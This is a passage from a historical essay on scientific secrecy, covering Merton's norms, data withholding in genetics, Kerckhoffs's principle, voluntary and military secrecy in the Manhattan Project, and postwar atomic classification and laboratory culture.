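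Common ownership conflicts most directly with secrecy. Every discovery builds on other people's work, so in Merton's account it belongs to the community, and the discoverer can claim only recognition. Boyle's law carries Robert Boyle's name, for example, but he had no say over who used it. Since nobody can give credit for a discovery they haven't heard of, a scientist has to publish to be rewarded. Merton's theory therefore doesn't require scientists to be selfless, and it explains why they quarrel so much over who discovered something first. It also explains the mixed feelings about Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. People admired his talent, but the novelist Aldous Huxley thought such a man selfish and anti-social.

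Merton believed fraud was rare in science because experts check one another's work, and he saw no good evidence that scientists are unusually honest. He expected more abuse where scientists deal mainly with lay people who can't check their claims. A secret laboratory could have this problem, since it reports to officials and few outside experts can contradict it.

However, Merton inferred the norms from scientists' writings, customs and indignation at misconduct, and didn't measure how often scientists followed them. He also argued that a breach can confirm a norm. During the First World War, scientists on both sides accused their enemies of nationalistic bias, an accusation that assumes scientists ought to be impartial. His argument is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test with examples of bad behaviour. Merton accepted that war puts loyalty to science and loyalty to country in conflict,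 and that which one a scientist follows depends on the circumstances.

### Two physicists who had kept the secret

Robert Oppenheimer spoke to the Los Alamos scientists on November 2, 1945, shortly after he resigned as their director. In the speech, which the laboratory titles *Farewell, Los Alamos* (1945), he called scientists' almost unanimous resistance to control and secrecy justified. He thought they had to be willing to put up with the inconvenience some had complained about, but he objected to secrecy because it "strikes at the very root of what science is". He didn't think anyone could be a scientist without placing the highest value on sharing knowledge with whoever was interested.

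Oppenheimer's career suggests that someone can sincerely believe in openness and still keep secrets for years. He had just spent the war running a secret laboratory, and in the same speech he declined to repeat what officials had told him in confidence. He wanted the United States to settle the question of secrecy with other countries, because atomic weapons endangered all of them, rather than simply publish what it knew.

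The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined the bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), he complained that postwar secrecy had split the world's scientists into separate camps, but his main argument was about peace. Bohr expected that as bombs became easier to make, countries would fear what their rivals were preparing in secret. He thought that only an international agreement could remove that fear, and that nobody could trust an agreement without access to other countries' laboratories and factories. He therefore wanted the countries that led in the technology to offer full mutual openness.

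Bohr had privately presented these ideas to President Roosevelt in 1944 and to the American government in 1948. He went public only after the United Nations negotiations had stalled. Oppenheimer later wrote in The New York Review of Books that Bohr understood how out of character an open world would be for the Soviet Union. Bohr's example supports this view less than his talk of an open world suggests, because he wanted governments to change the rules together and respected the existing rules while he tried to persuade them.

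### Whether secret fields decay

By 1950 there was some evidence that science could advance in secret. In *Secret science* (1950), the Los Alamos physicist John Manley wrote that considerable parts of physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, metallurgy and mathematics were advancing under legal secrecy, though he presented this as a break with scientific tradition.

A secret field might stay healthy if enough experts inside it can read one another's work. If each competent reader independently has a 5% chance of noticing a particular mistake, five readers will catch it 23% of the time, 20 readers 64% of the time, and 100 readers more than 99% of the time. A laboratory where a hundred experts can read one another's reports may therefore lose little by excluding everyone else. It would lose much more by dividing those experts into isolated groups of five. This calculation overstates the laboratory's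 chance of catching mistakes, because colleagues who trained together and share assumptions tend to miss the same ones.

The history of controlled fusion, the attempt to generate power by joining light atoms, supports both sides. In *Secrets*, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein recalls that he needed a clearance to attend a seminar on it at Los Alamos in 1957. A little more than a year later, American, British and Soviet scientists presented their work at a conference in Geneva, and the Russians turned out to have more to teach than to learn. Secrecy had kept American researchers from learning about better work elsewhere, but the Soviet scientists had also done that work in secret.

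Bernstein also tells of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviet Union captured and put to work on centrifuges for separating uranium. Zippe had only an antiquated Russian model and outdated literature, yet he produced a much more efficient design. At a meeting in Holland in 1957, after his release, he found that his design was far better than anything on display. Secrecy may well have slowed Zippe down, but it clearly didn't prevent first-rate engineering.

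Secrecy's damage to the reward system is easier to see. In 1969 Keith Brueckner, the Los Alamos consultant who worried about military support for science, applied for patents on using lasers in fusion. Officials told him the work was classified. Weapons researchers had already had the same ideas, but because their work was secret, Brueckner could argue that he had invented his version independently and perhaps first. The weapons researchers couldn't publish to claim the credit, which in Merton's theory is the only thing a discoverer owns.

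Secrecy can also be useful because science depends on publication. A government that hides a discovery usually hopes its rivals will keep making mistakes, as German scientists did with graphite, but researchers on its own side may keep making them too.

### What scientists do with their own results

Ian Mitroff, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, made one of the best-known challenges to Merton. In *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, he describes a study of 42 of the most prestigious scientists who worked on the Apollo moon rocks. He interviewed each of them four times over three and a half years, between moon landings. Virtually all laughed at the idea of the unbiased, dispassionate observer. They defended strong commitment to a theory as a source of energy, and one argued that science needs biased people so that somebody makes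 the case for each side.

Mitroff (1974) concluded in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* that each of Merton's norms has an opposite that science also needs. The opposite of common ownership includes secrecy about one's own work. This is a serious problem for the view that scientists regard all secrecy as wrong. But the sample was small and unusual, and keeping a moon-rock analysis private until it is ready is very different from never publishing it.

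A larger survey of geneticists gives a better idea of how often scientists withhold data or materials. Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues got survey replies from 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main government funder of medical research. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), 47% of the geneticists who had asked colleagues for data or materials behind a published finding had been refused at least once in three years. Only 12% admitted refusing such a request.

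Some respondents probably forgot or played down their own refusals, but the two figures are less contradictory than they look. If a geneticist makes eight requests and colleagues refuse one request in 13, the chance of at least one refusal is about 47%. Nearly half of researchers could therefore have had a request refused even in a field where scientists grant more than 90% of requests.

Geneticists also held apparently conflicting beliefs. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002) reports that 91% agreed at least somewhat that scientists should share results freely with all their peers. But 51% agreed that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority, so at least 42% agreed with both. About 30% had withheld unpublished results from other academics in the previous three years. Among those who had, 75% said protecting their students' ability to publish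 was very important and 67% said the same of their own, while only 21% said so of agreements with industry sponsors. Their caution had some basis, as 35% of those who had shared early said someone else had then beaten them to publication. But more than half said sharing had led to collaboration and new publications.

Later studies found much the same. In a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the life sciences, *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* found that 23.0% had been refused a request about published research and 7.9% had refused someone else's. A 2013 repeat of the 2000 survey of established scientists found no significant change in the proportions who had refused requests or been refused, although the response rate fell from 64% to 41%. *Mine, Yours, Ours?* checked whether data from studies of human genetic variation was available,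 rather than relying on scientists' memories. At first, 23.2% of the datasets were unavailable, and 16.6% remained so after repeated emails to the authors.

Rules can strengthen the norm. In *Codifying Collegiality*, Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell (2014) report that 65% of life scientists in the 2013 survey thought NIH policies had encouraged them to share. When journals required authors to post a detailed description of their methods online, 92% said they always did so, though scientists who broke sharing rules rarely faced any penalty. One NIH policy required researchers to deposit certain genetic data immediately but gave them 12 months in which only they and their collaborators could publish papers based on it, so they could share the data without giving up the chance to publish first.

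### Ciphers and open code

Cryptographers have a further reason to publish, which goes back to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, in the translation in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle and take it to mean that a system should be secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's version, "The enemy knows the system."

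The reason is partly practical. An army can change a key in minutes, but replacing every cipher machine could take years, and the enemy needs to capture only one to learn how they all work. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A computer trying a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all.

That protection fails if the cipher has a flaw that lets an attacker skip most of the search. Designers usually can't prove that no such flaw exists, and their own failure to find one is weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if many skilled people, including some who want to embarrass the designer, have tried for years and failed.

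From 1997 to 2001, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used this method to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher for general use. Cryptographers from around the world submitted designs and tried to break one another's, and two Belgians won. This testing let the US government rely on a foreign design without having to trust its designers. Berson (2020) credits the competition with producing a cipher that people quickly adopted worldwide, and American and European organizers have copied its format since.

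Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't oblige anyone to publish. An intelligence agency can design a cipher on the assumption that the enemy will steal it, have its own experts attack it, and still keep it secret. But the agency can't convince a foreign bank that the cipher has no hidden weakness. NIST calls trust crucial to the adoption of strong algorithms. The case for publishing is therefore stronger for ciphers that the public will use than for those that only one army needs.

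Open-source programmers work by posting their code where anyone may read, copy and change it. A stranger who finds a mistake can send a correction, which the maintainers discuss in public and, if they accept it, include in the next version. Some licences also require anyone who distributes a modified version to provide its source code. A secrecy rule would therefore stop the collaboration rather than only delay a report about it. Publication lets people check the code, but does not guarantee that they will find its flaws promptly. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library, for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

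### Which secrets scientists accept

Scientists value openness but allow exceptions. Most accept a colleague's wish to keep a result private until the paper is ready. They are more divided about patents. Merton thought patents incompatible with common ownership, but he noted that Einstein and others took them out, and that some scientists did so to keep their inventions available to the public. A patent also normally requires the inventor to publish the details. Many scientists accept secrecy when publication would be dangerous, as the fission physicists did in 1940. Similarly, open-source maintainers often keep a security flaw quiet until they have a fix.

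Scientists usually choose these forms of secrecy themselves and expect them to end. The risk of losing priority grows with the length of the delay. If rivals have a 20% chance each year of publishing the same discovery, a sixty-day review, like the one in Leonard Adleman's grant, carries about a 4% risk, while a ten-year delay carries an 89% risk. A guarantee of later credit, such as the original dates that journals promised the fission physicists, removes much of this risk. Classification usually offers neither a short delay nor public credit.

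Scientists seem to resist secrecy most when an outside authority imposes it on basic findings without giving a reason or an end date. This is partly an inference, since the geneticists answered questions about colleagues and companies, not a government, but it fits the outcry over the secrecy order on George Davida's encryption device.

Nuclear scientists and cryptographers both believed in openness, so that norm alone can't explain why they responded so differently to secrecy. A bomb designer could regard a particular design as dangerous engineering and still publish other physics. But a cryptographer who couldn't publish a cipher had no comparable way to show its users that it was secure.

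## Consent and friction in the Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project is a useful first test of the three views, because the same physicists went through several kinds of secrecy in six years. They failed to agree on a voluntary scheme in 1939 and succeeded in 1940. From 1942 they worked under Army rules in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb. Enrico Fermi led the early nuclear work at Columbia University. In a talk that *Physics Today* published in 1955, after his death, he said that physicists, not generals or security officers, had started the secrecy, and that the man mostly responsible was Leo Szilard. (Fermi may have been partly joking, according to Quist, but the history supports him.)

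### Szilard's campaign in 1939

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about nuclear explosives for years. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to the historian Weart in *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought Szilard's ideas were unworkable and found scientific secrecy entirely alien.

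In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that neutrons, uncharged particles from the atomic nucleus, could split uranium. If each split released new neutrons, and on average more than one of them split another nucleus, the result would be a growing chain reaction. Szilard wanted to keep any such finding from Germany. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi first answered "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

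On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was likely to look for the same neutrons. He made a weak request for secrecy, calling the letter a precaution and saying he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French published their discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

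The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi wanted to publish, but said that this was a democracy and agreed to wait if the majority wanted to. On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

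Joliot-Curie's group first replied that the proposal to withhold publication was very reasonable but too late, then said they would publish. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his group thought a bomb was many years away. They also feared that rivals would publish first, which could cost them the money to develop nuclear power. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. An American news release had also wrongly suggested that a laboratory in Washington had beaten them to the discovery.

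But in his correspondence with Szilard, Joliot-Curie accepted a secrecy agreement in principle, provided that it covered every laboratory able to work on the question. This is very close to what Levi calls contingent consent.

Szilard's American colleagues then published too. On April 22 the French group estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

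### Why a similar plan worked in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German scientists began to withhold their work on fission, but most Americans kept publishing. Szilard held back a paper of his own and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who withheld their work. Fermi, one of the most important people involved, thought even this voluntary secrecy absurd. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the graphite measurement that German scientists later got wrong, and gave way only after George Pegram, the head of the physics department, took Szilard's side.

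In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on neptunium, which decays into plutonium. The two had not realized that their work was relevant to bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the paper's publication.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already arranging a solution through the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history of 1945, describes a purely voluntary scheme in which journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who usually circulated them among a small group of physicists and then told the editors whether to print them.

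The war explains Breit's success better than his promise to publish the papers later with their original dates, because the failed 1939 plan had also protected authors' priority. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The war had also reduced the risk of losing a discovery to a foreign rival, since the British were already silent and France was collapsing.

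Breit also had better standing than Szilard, who in 1939 had neither a job nor a home. Breit was a new member of the National Academy and could write to editors on behalf of one of its committees. In an interview with Weart (*Gregory Breit*, 1975), he recalled leaving Szilard off his list of advisers because some colleagues were prejudiced against Szilard.

The editors also made the scheme much more reliable. Suppose ten laboratories can make a dangerous discovery and each has a 90% chance of withholding it. The chance that all ten withhold it is only about 35%. If editors catch nine in ten of the papers that the laboratories fail to withhold, the chance that nothing is published rises to about 90%. Editors could also catch honest mistakes like the neptunium paper, which goodwill at Berkeley would not have prevented.

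Breit's committee had less and less to do as physicists moved into war work and stopped submitting papers. Its success in keeping research out of print also revealed the secrecy. Quist reports that a Russian physicist noticed the lack of American articles on the atomic nucleus and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

### Groves's rules and the bargain at Los Alamos

Quist traces compartmentalization to the National Defense Research Committee, a body led mostly by civilian scientists, which adopted it in 1940 to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, enforced it more strictly and became notorious for it among scientists.

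Groves had reasons for secrecy besides stopping spies. He testified in 1954 that if the leading scientists had known about the whole project, they would have wasted time on interesting problems outside their own jobs. Secrecy also kept the project away from Congress. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein argues that Congress was a bigger threat to finishing the bomb quickly than Germany or Japan, because it could have shut the project down.

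Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had probably kept the United States from having a bomb before the invasion of Europe. He thought American scientists would have seen in 1940 that a uranium bomb was feasible if they had been free to combine what they knew. Nobody can test that, and Szilard had a grievance. His account of how scientists behaved is more useful. He said they followed the rules at first and later broke them on purpose rather than slow the work. Colleagues from other sites came to his office to tell him things he wasn't supposed to know, and asked only that he not name them to the Army.

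The damage from compartmentalization wasn't always as clear as the scientists remembered. The danger that Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain may have been smaller than he thought. J. M. Googin told Quist in 1988 that the plant's staff knew about the risk and had designed their equipment for it.

At Los Alamos, by contrast, the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* of February 1943 (Groves and Conant, 1943) made Oppenheimer responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families. The guards would enforce the precautions he thought necessary. Under the letter, the scientists were also to become Army officers in 1944 or later, but they never did.

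Oppenheimer knew that this freedom was conditional. According to minutes published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, he told a planning meeting that March that if they mishandled secrecy, they would "get clamped down on so completely that a lot of us will leave". He insisted on open discussion among the scientists, including a weekly colloquium where they could hear about the whole project. In an official history of the laboratory, David Hawkins writes that the colloquium served more to maintain a sense of common effort than to provide information.

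In exchange, the scientists accepted isolation. They lived behind a fence on a remote mesa and needed Groves's permission to visit other sites. Even approved contact was slow. Groves had the physicist John Manley write out his laboratory's questions for Oak Ridge in advance, and Manley replied, "The list is not exhausted—I am."

This bargain fits the consent view fairly well, since the scientists had a say in the rules and knew what their work was for. But Oppenheimer's warning also suggests that they had some power, because the Army needed them and they could leave.

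### Condon leaves, and others bend the rules

Edward Condon, a well-known physicist, came to Los Alamos as Oppenheimer's deputy in the spring of 1943 and resigned within weeks. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Edward Condon* attributes his resignation to clashes with Groves and the intense security. In his resignation letter, Condon wrote that he couldn't judge whether the security policy was wise because he didn't know how much spying the enemy was doing. But he found it depressing, especially the talk of censoring mail and telephone calls.

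Morse (1976), in *Edward Uhler Condon*, gives Condon's radar work at Westinghouse as a more ordinary reason for his limited role. Morse also records Condon's dislike of military control over science, so both reasons may have mattered. Condon didn't turn against the bomb, though, and in the same year he arranged for Westinghouse to build the huge magnets the project used to separate uranium.

Those who stayed found smaller ways to resist. Censors inspected every letter in and out of Los Alamos, and they questioned Feynman about the coded puzzles he and his wife exchanged. Feynman found a hole in the fence and kept walking out through the gate and back in through the hole until a guard noticed. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), mail censorship frustrated everyone, but many veterans later argued that it had been essential. They may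 have remembered it more kindly because the project succeeded.

All these people thought the method of secrecy wasteful, insulting or bad for research, but they still wanted to keep the bomb from Germany. Scientists who told colleagues more than the rules allowed were usually trying to finish the bomb sooner.

Some of the best evidence that physicists agreed with this purpose comes from people outside the project. Oppenheimer testified in 1945 that probably every physicist in the country had known a year earlier what Los Alamos was doing, and that they hadn't talked because talking was against the national interest. "Every" is surely an exaggeration, but the chemist Harold Urey also said that the project had been obvious to scientific friends who didn't work on it. These people had no project job or clearance to lose, though wartime espionage law still applied to them.

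### Dissent over the purpose

A few scientists began to question the project's purpose once Germany was losing. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the British team at Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. Security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union. Rotblat agreed not to tell his colleagues the real reason he was leaving, returned to Liverpool and kept the bomb's design secret.

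At the project's Chicago laboratory, the physicist James Franck, a refugee from Germany, chaired a committee of seven scientists, including Szilard. The Franck Report of June 1945 urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. The committee also questioned the value of secrecy after the war, arguing that Soviet scientists already understood the basic facts and could repeat the American work within a few years, even if the United States tried to keep it secret. But they made this argument in a secret report, which Franck took to Washington for the Secretary of War.

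In July Szilard, then chief physicist at the Chicago laboratory, organized a petition to President Truman. He and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had first refused to surrender on terms that the United States had made public in detail. Oppenheimer discouraged people from circulating the petition at Los Alamos. Szilard sent it through official channels, where Groves held it up, and Truman never saw it. After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition. Although it contained nothing that would help anyone build a bomb, the Army classified it, and Szilard held it back.

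These men disagreed with the government about the most important decision of the project but still kept its technical secrets. Someone who thinks a weapon is too dangerous to use has good reason not to spread its design, whatever they think of the government that owns it. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who passed secrets to the Soviet Union, were exceptions.

### Why they kept quiet

Fear of a German bomb best explains how secrecy began. Weisskopf recalled that he and Szilard's other allies were very much afraid of the Nazis. In *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him*, Oppenheimer (1954) describes a "continuing, smoldering fury" about the treatment of Jews in Germany, where he had relatives.

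Refugees felt this danger early. The Smyth Report says American-born physicists, by contrast, were so unused to military applications of their science that they hardly realized what needed to be done. But not all refugees accepted secrecy. Fermi had left Italy because its race laws affected his Jewish wife, and he still opposed secrecy in 1939 and 1940. Fuchs, who had fled the Nazis, passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

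Scientists probably accepted secrecy more easily because they expected it to end. Breit's promise of later publication wasn't empty. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes 1946 letters between Condon, Richard Tolman and the journal editor John Tate about whether to publish results withheld during the war.

Military power explains almost nothing about 1940, when the government left the physicists to organize their own censorship. It matters more after 1942. Scientists signed secrecy pledges, and the terms for Los Alamos covered deferment from the draft, so a young man who quit had to worry about the draft as well as his next job. Breit thought that many scientists wanted the project because it let them continue their research and advance their postwar careers, as the power view would predict.

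Nearly everyone kept working and kept quiet after Germany surrendered in May 1945, so secrecy clearly didn't depend only on fear of a German bomb. But this is weak evidence that the scientists approved of secrecy for its own sake. The war with Japan was still going on, Hiroshima was only three months away, and the penalties for breaking secrecy hadn't changed. Many had also worked on the bomb for years and wanted to see whether it would work. By October, scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge were openly campaigning against a bill that would have continued strict secrecy and given the military significant control over peacetime atomic research.

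## Why nuclear scientists lived with classification after 1945

In October 1945, many younger veterans of the Manhattan Project were fighting the May-Johnson bill, which Oppenheimer and a few other senior figures supported. The bill's opponents founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. So nuclear scientists didn't simply carry their wartime habits into peacetime. In *A tale of openness and secrecy*, Wellerstein (2012) writes that the federation's founders argued there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet physicists could discover the same facts about nature. They thought secrecy would slow the Soviets only slightly and do a lot of damage to American science.

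Physicists lobbied for civilian control of atomic energy, as Roebke (2021) describes in *To the Grave*, and Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission but kept the secrecy the campaigners had opposed. That December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill that would have left basic research free and restricted only the related technical information. Quist writes that Congress found it hard to draw a line between the two. The Atomic Energy Act that President Truman signed on August 1, 1946 therefore covered nearly everything. Its new category, Restricted Data, included the production of uranium and plutonium and their use for power, as well as weapons.

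News of Soviet spying also made the law stricter. In early 1946, while a congressional committee was working on the bill, General Groves leaked information about a spy ring in Canada. Wilson (2021), reviewing Wellerstein's book in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, suggests that Restricted Data might never have existed without the leak. Roebke, reviewing the same book, more cautiously calls this part of the story credible speculation.

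According to Quist, the law didn't shock scientists more because so many leading academics had spent the war on secret work that peacetime controls seemed less strange than they would have in 1939.

### The Philadelphia manuscript

In the autumn of 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania tested the "no secret" argument by giving a series of seminars on atomic energy, led by William Stephens, an assistant professor of physics. They had all worked on radar during the war, not on the bomb, so they had no legal duty to keep the bomb project's secrets. They used pre-war papers and the Smyth Report, the government's official history of the project. The test depended on none of them being an expert on the topics they presented. They turned their notes into a book and wrote in its introduction that any physicist in any country could have worked out the contents from published sources.

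One chapter described implosion, a method that squeezes the bomb material evenly from all sides. The Smyth Report had mentioned only the method of firing one piece of bomb material into another. The Nagasaki bomb had used implosion, and the government kept the idea secret until 1951.

Reviewers for the publisher, McGraw-Hill, warned that some of the text was probably classified. The authors held a press conference to denounce censorship, but then agreed to send the manuscript to the War Department. It reached Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, and the physicist John Manley. The two men could ask the authors to leave out every mention of how to assemble a bomb, but a more specific request would have shown which of the book's ideas was right. Bradbury urged the department to state only that the book didn't involve project work.

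Groves insisted that the passage on implosion had to go. An officer travelled to Philadelphia and told the authors they must have seen secret reports, because they knew the word "implosion". Stephens replied that it was in the dictionary. The authors agreed to drop the passage if Groves would state in writing that they were not under suspicion. They dropped it, but Groves never sent the letter.

When the Atomic Energy Commission took charge in January 1947, its members apparently didn't know about the agreement. Thirty or forty copies of the draft were in circulation, and an FBI agent suggested that Stephens list the recipients from memory. Stephens was reluctant to do so until he knew what would happen to them. The book came out in late 1948 and attracted almost no attention. Around the same time, Robert Vought, who had worked on it as a graduate student, faced a security clearance hearing,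 and his part in the book was one of the charges against him.

The authors seem to have been right about the science, although William Parsons, who had armed the Hiroshima bomb, suspected them of checking their guesses by talking to former Los Alamos physicists. They still gave in to the censorship, out of resignation. Wellerstein doubts that they would have won by refusing, and nothing in the story suggests that they had come to think the censorship justified.

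### Tolman's committee and the release of basic science

Most physicists never had to challenge the law, because the government gradually released much of what they wanted to publish. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, scientists pressed for freedom of research in late 1945, and the companies that had worked on the bomb pressed the Army to declassify their reports. Groves asked his scientific adviser Richard Tolman to draft a policy. Tolman chose a committee of seven scientists, including Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Harold Urey, which delivered its first report on November 17.

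In his 1950 account of the system, which he helped to run, Manley quotes the committee's reasoning. The members didn't believe that hiding scientific information could make the country safer in the long run. Their support for secrecy depended on how soon they expected war. They thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control would "weaken us disastrously" by about 1965.

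The committee sorted information into three classes. It recommended immediate release of the first, which covered basic science, medical research, general-purpose instruments and the elementary theory of reactors. The second class included the nuclear properties of certain isotopes and the theory of production plants, and its release would depend on international events. The third class, which covered weapon designs, stockpiles and production figures, would stay secret until the threat of atomic war had really diminished. The committee put most of the chemistry, metallurgy and ordinary physics of even the sensitive elements in the first class, so Johnston (2011), in *Security and the shaping of identity for nuclear specialists*, is only partly right that it generally chose to withhold facts of nature as well as engineering data.

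Scientists also helped decide which papers could be released. A laboratory director first approved a paper, then a scientist in the same field checked it against a secret guide, and a central office made the final decision. At first the Army refused to release anything that the guide didn't specifically list as unclassified, but after several scientists complained, it accepted that the reviewer's judgement should count. Hans Bethe sat on a subcommittee that advised on theoretical nuclear physics. This role in reviewing gave scientists inside the system much of the voice that Tyler considers part of fair treatment, but it gave no voice to outsiders such as the Philadelphia authors.

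By the end of 1946 the reviewers had released about 500 documents, which many outside scientists dismissed as insignificant. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, gives figures for later reviews:

| Period | Documents reviewed | Declassified | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947 | about 1,200 | more than 1,000 | over 83% |
| 1955–56 | 30,773 | 10,916 | 35% |
| 1957 | 18,677 | 9,076 | 49% |
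| 1971–78 | about 2,782,000 | about 1,457,000 | 52% |

These percentages don't show whether the rules became stricter or looser, because the reviews covered different kinds of documents. In 1947, laboratory directors probably picked papers they expected to pass. The reviews of the 1950s covered technical reports that might help companies build reactors.

In 1948 the commission made a change that probably mattered more to working scientists. It listed fields of research it considered unclassified and let laboratory directors release reports in those fields themselves. Of the 1,250 papers declassified in 1949, 60% never went through the central office. The Energy Department later estimated that all the basic science was open by 1953 and all the information on civilian nuclear power by 1959. Only about half of the information on weapon technology was open by 1993.

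Manley still had plenty of complaints. He blamed a postwar panic for the belief that anything connected with the atom must be secret. He also described how a full-time employee's general article on the hydrogen bomb might pass through as many as ten commission offices and divisions, then committees of Congress and the military, before reaching the president. But he reported fairly wide agreement that a core of information should stay secret. Reviewers disagreed about how much of the surrounding material to protect with it.

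### Inside the laboratories

A few months after the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Truman ordered an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb. According to Physics Today's *About Secrecy* (1950), debates about the morality of the new weapon usually ended with the conclusion that the country must build it if it was possible. For scientists who accepted that, or who believed that American bombs deterred a Soviet attack, keeping the designs secret was part of the work. The historian Peter Westwick's *Secret Science* (2000) describes scientists' acceptance of secrecy as a pragmatic and patriotic adjustment to the Cold War.

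Scientists in the national laboratories also built a partial substitute for open science, with secret conferences, secret publications and overlapping committees. Johnston describes similar arrangements among the engineers and scientists who developed reactors. The Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology, which opened in 1950, admitted only vetted American citizens for its first ten years, and the first journals with details of atomic energy had a restricted circulation. A scientist could therefore still win the recognition that Merton thought so important, but only from colleagues with clearances.

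The work itself could be attractive. Funding was generous, and the government asked few questions about how the laboratories spent it. Alvin Weinberg, who later directed Oak Ridge, compared the early reactor designers to "children in a toy factory".

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson was an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco until he debated a scientist from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and came away impressed. In 1987 he moved to Livermore to study its weapons designers. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that three-quarters of the weapons scientists were active Christians and that an unexpected number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Many wanted neither the grant applications and tenure battles of a university nor the narrower research of a company. But Gusterson said they had "mortgaged their careers" to national defence. They couldn't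 discuss their work at home and might be unable to show a future employer what they had done.

Secrecy could also confer status. Yee (1998), in *Nuclear Rites*, reports that Gusterson treated getting a clearance as a rite of passage, and MIT Technology Review (1997) says the security checks reinforced scientists' pride in their skill and patriotism. In a passage reproduced in LASG's *Working with Secrets*, Gusterson writes that secrecy made the scientists a privileged but somewhat isolated elite, encouraged loyalty to the group, and subjected them to a vague surveillance that they could start to impose on themselves. If he is right, secrecy itself produced some of the approval he observed, so that approval can't explain why scientists first accepted secrecy. His fieldwork also began more than forty years after the war, among people who had chosen to work at the laboratory and stayed.

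The journalist Debra Rosenthal interviewed scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, for a 1990 book, and many of them were less content. The extracts in *Working with Secrets* may lean towards complaints because the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the laboratories, chose them. Most of the scientists told Rosenthal they regretted that their secret research did nothing to advance their field. One physicist called classification "an abomination from a scientific standpoint", and a young designer at Los Alamos said people could do very bad technical work without anyone knowing. Another scientist said leaving got harder with time because classified projects can't go on a public résumé, so the rest of the profession gradually loses track of you.

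Scientists who couldn't bear classification could work elsewhere, at least early in their careers. Johnston notes that specialists denied posts at the national laboratories often found unclassified work at companies or universities. At Chalk River, Canada's reactor laboratory, the director warned that some staff were free to publish and would very likely leave if they lost that freedom. Other scientists did both secret and open work. Inference describes how the theorist Francis Low visited Los Alamos in the summer of 1957 and went to Nevada to watch bomb tests. Once basic nuclear physics was open, a physicist could refuse all secret work and still have a career in the subject.

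### Investigations, the Oppenheimer hearing and Bethe's article

The government itself screened out some scientists. Johnston calls the first cohort of nuclear specialists "a politically filtered generation". Roebke reports that the FBI investigated more than 140,000 people in less than two years, including students with federal grants. Many scientists lost jobs or clearances, and a few lost their citizenship. At Argonne, the main American reactor laboratory, an anonymous report could trigger an investigation of a current employee. A suspended worker might never learn the charges or question the witnesses, because the commission wouldn't reveal its sources.

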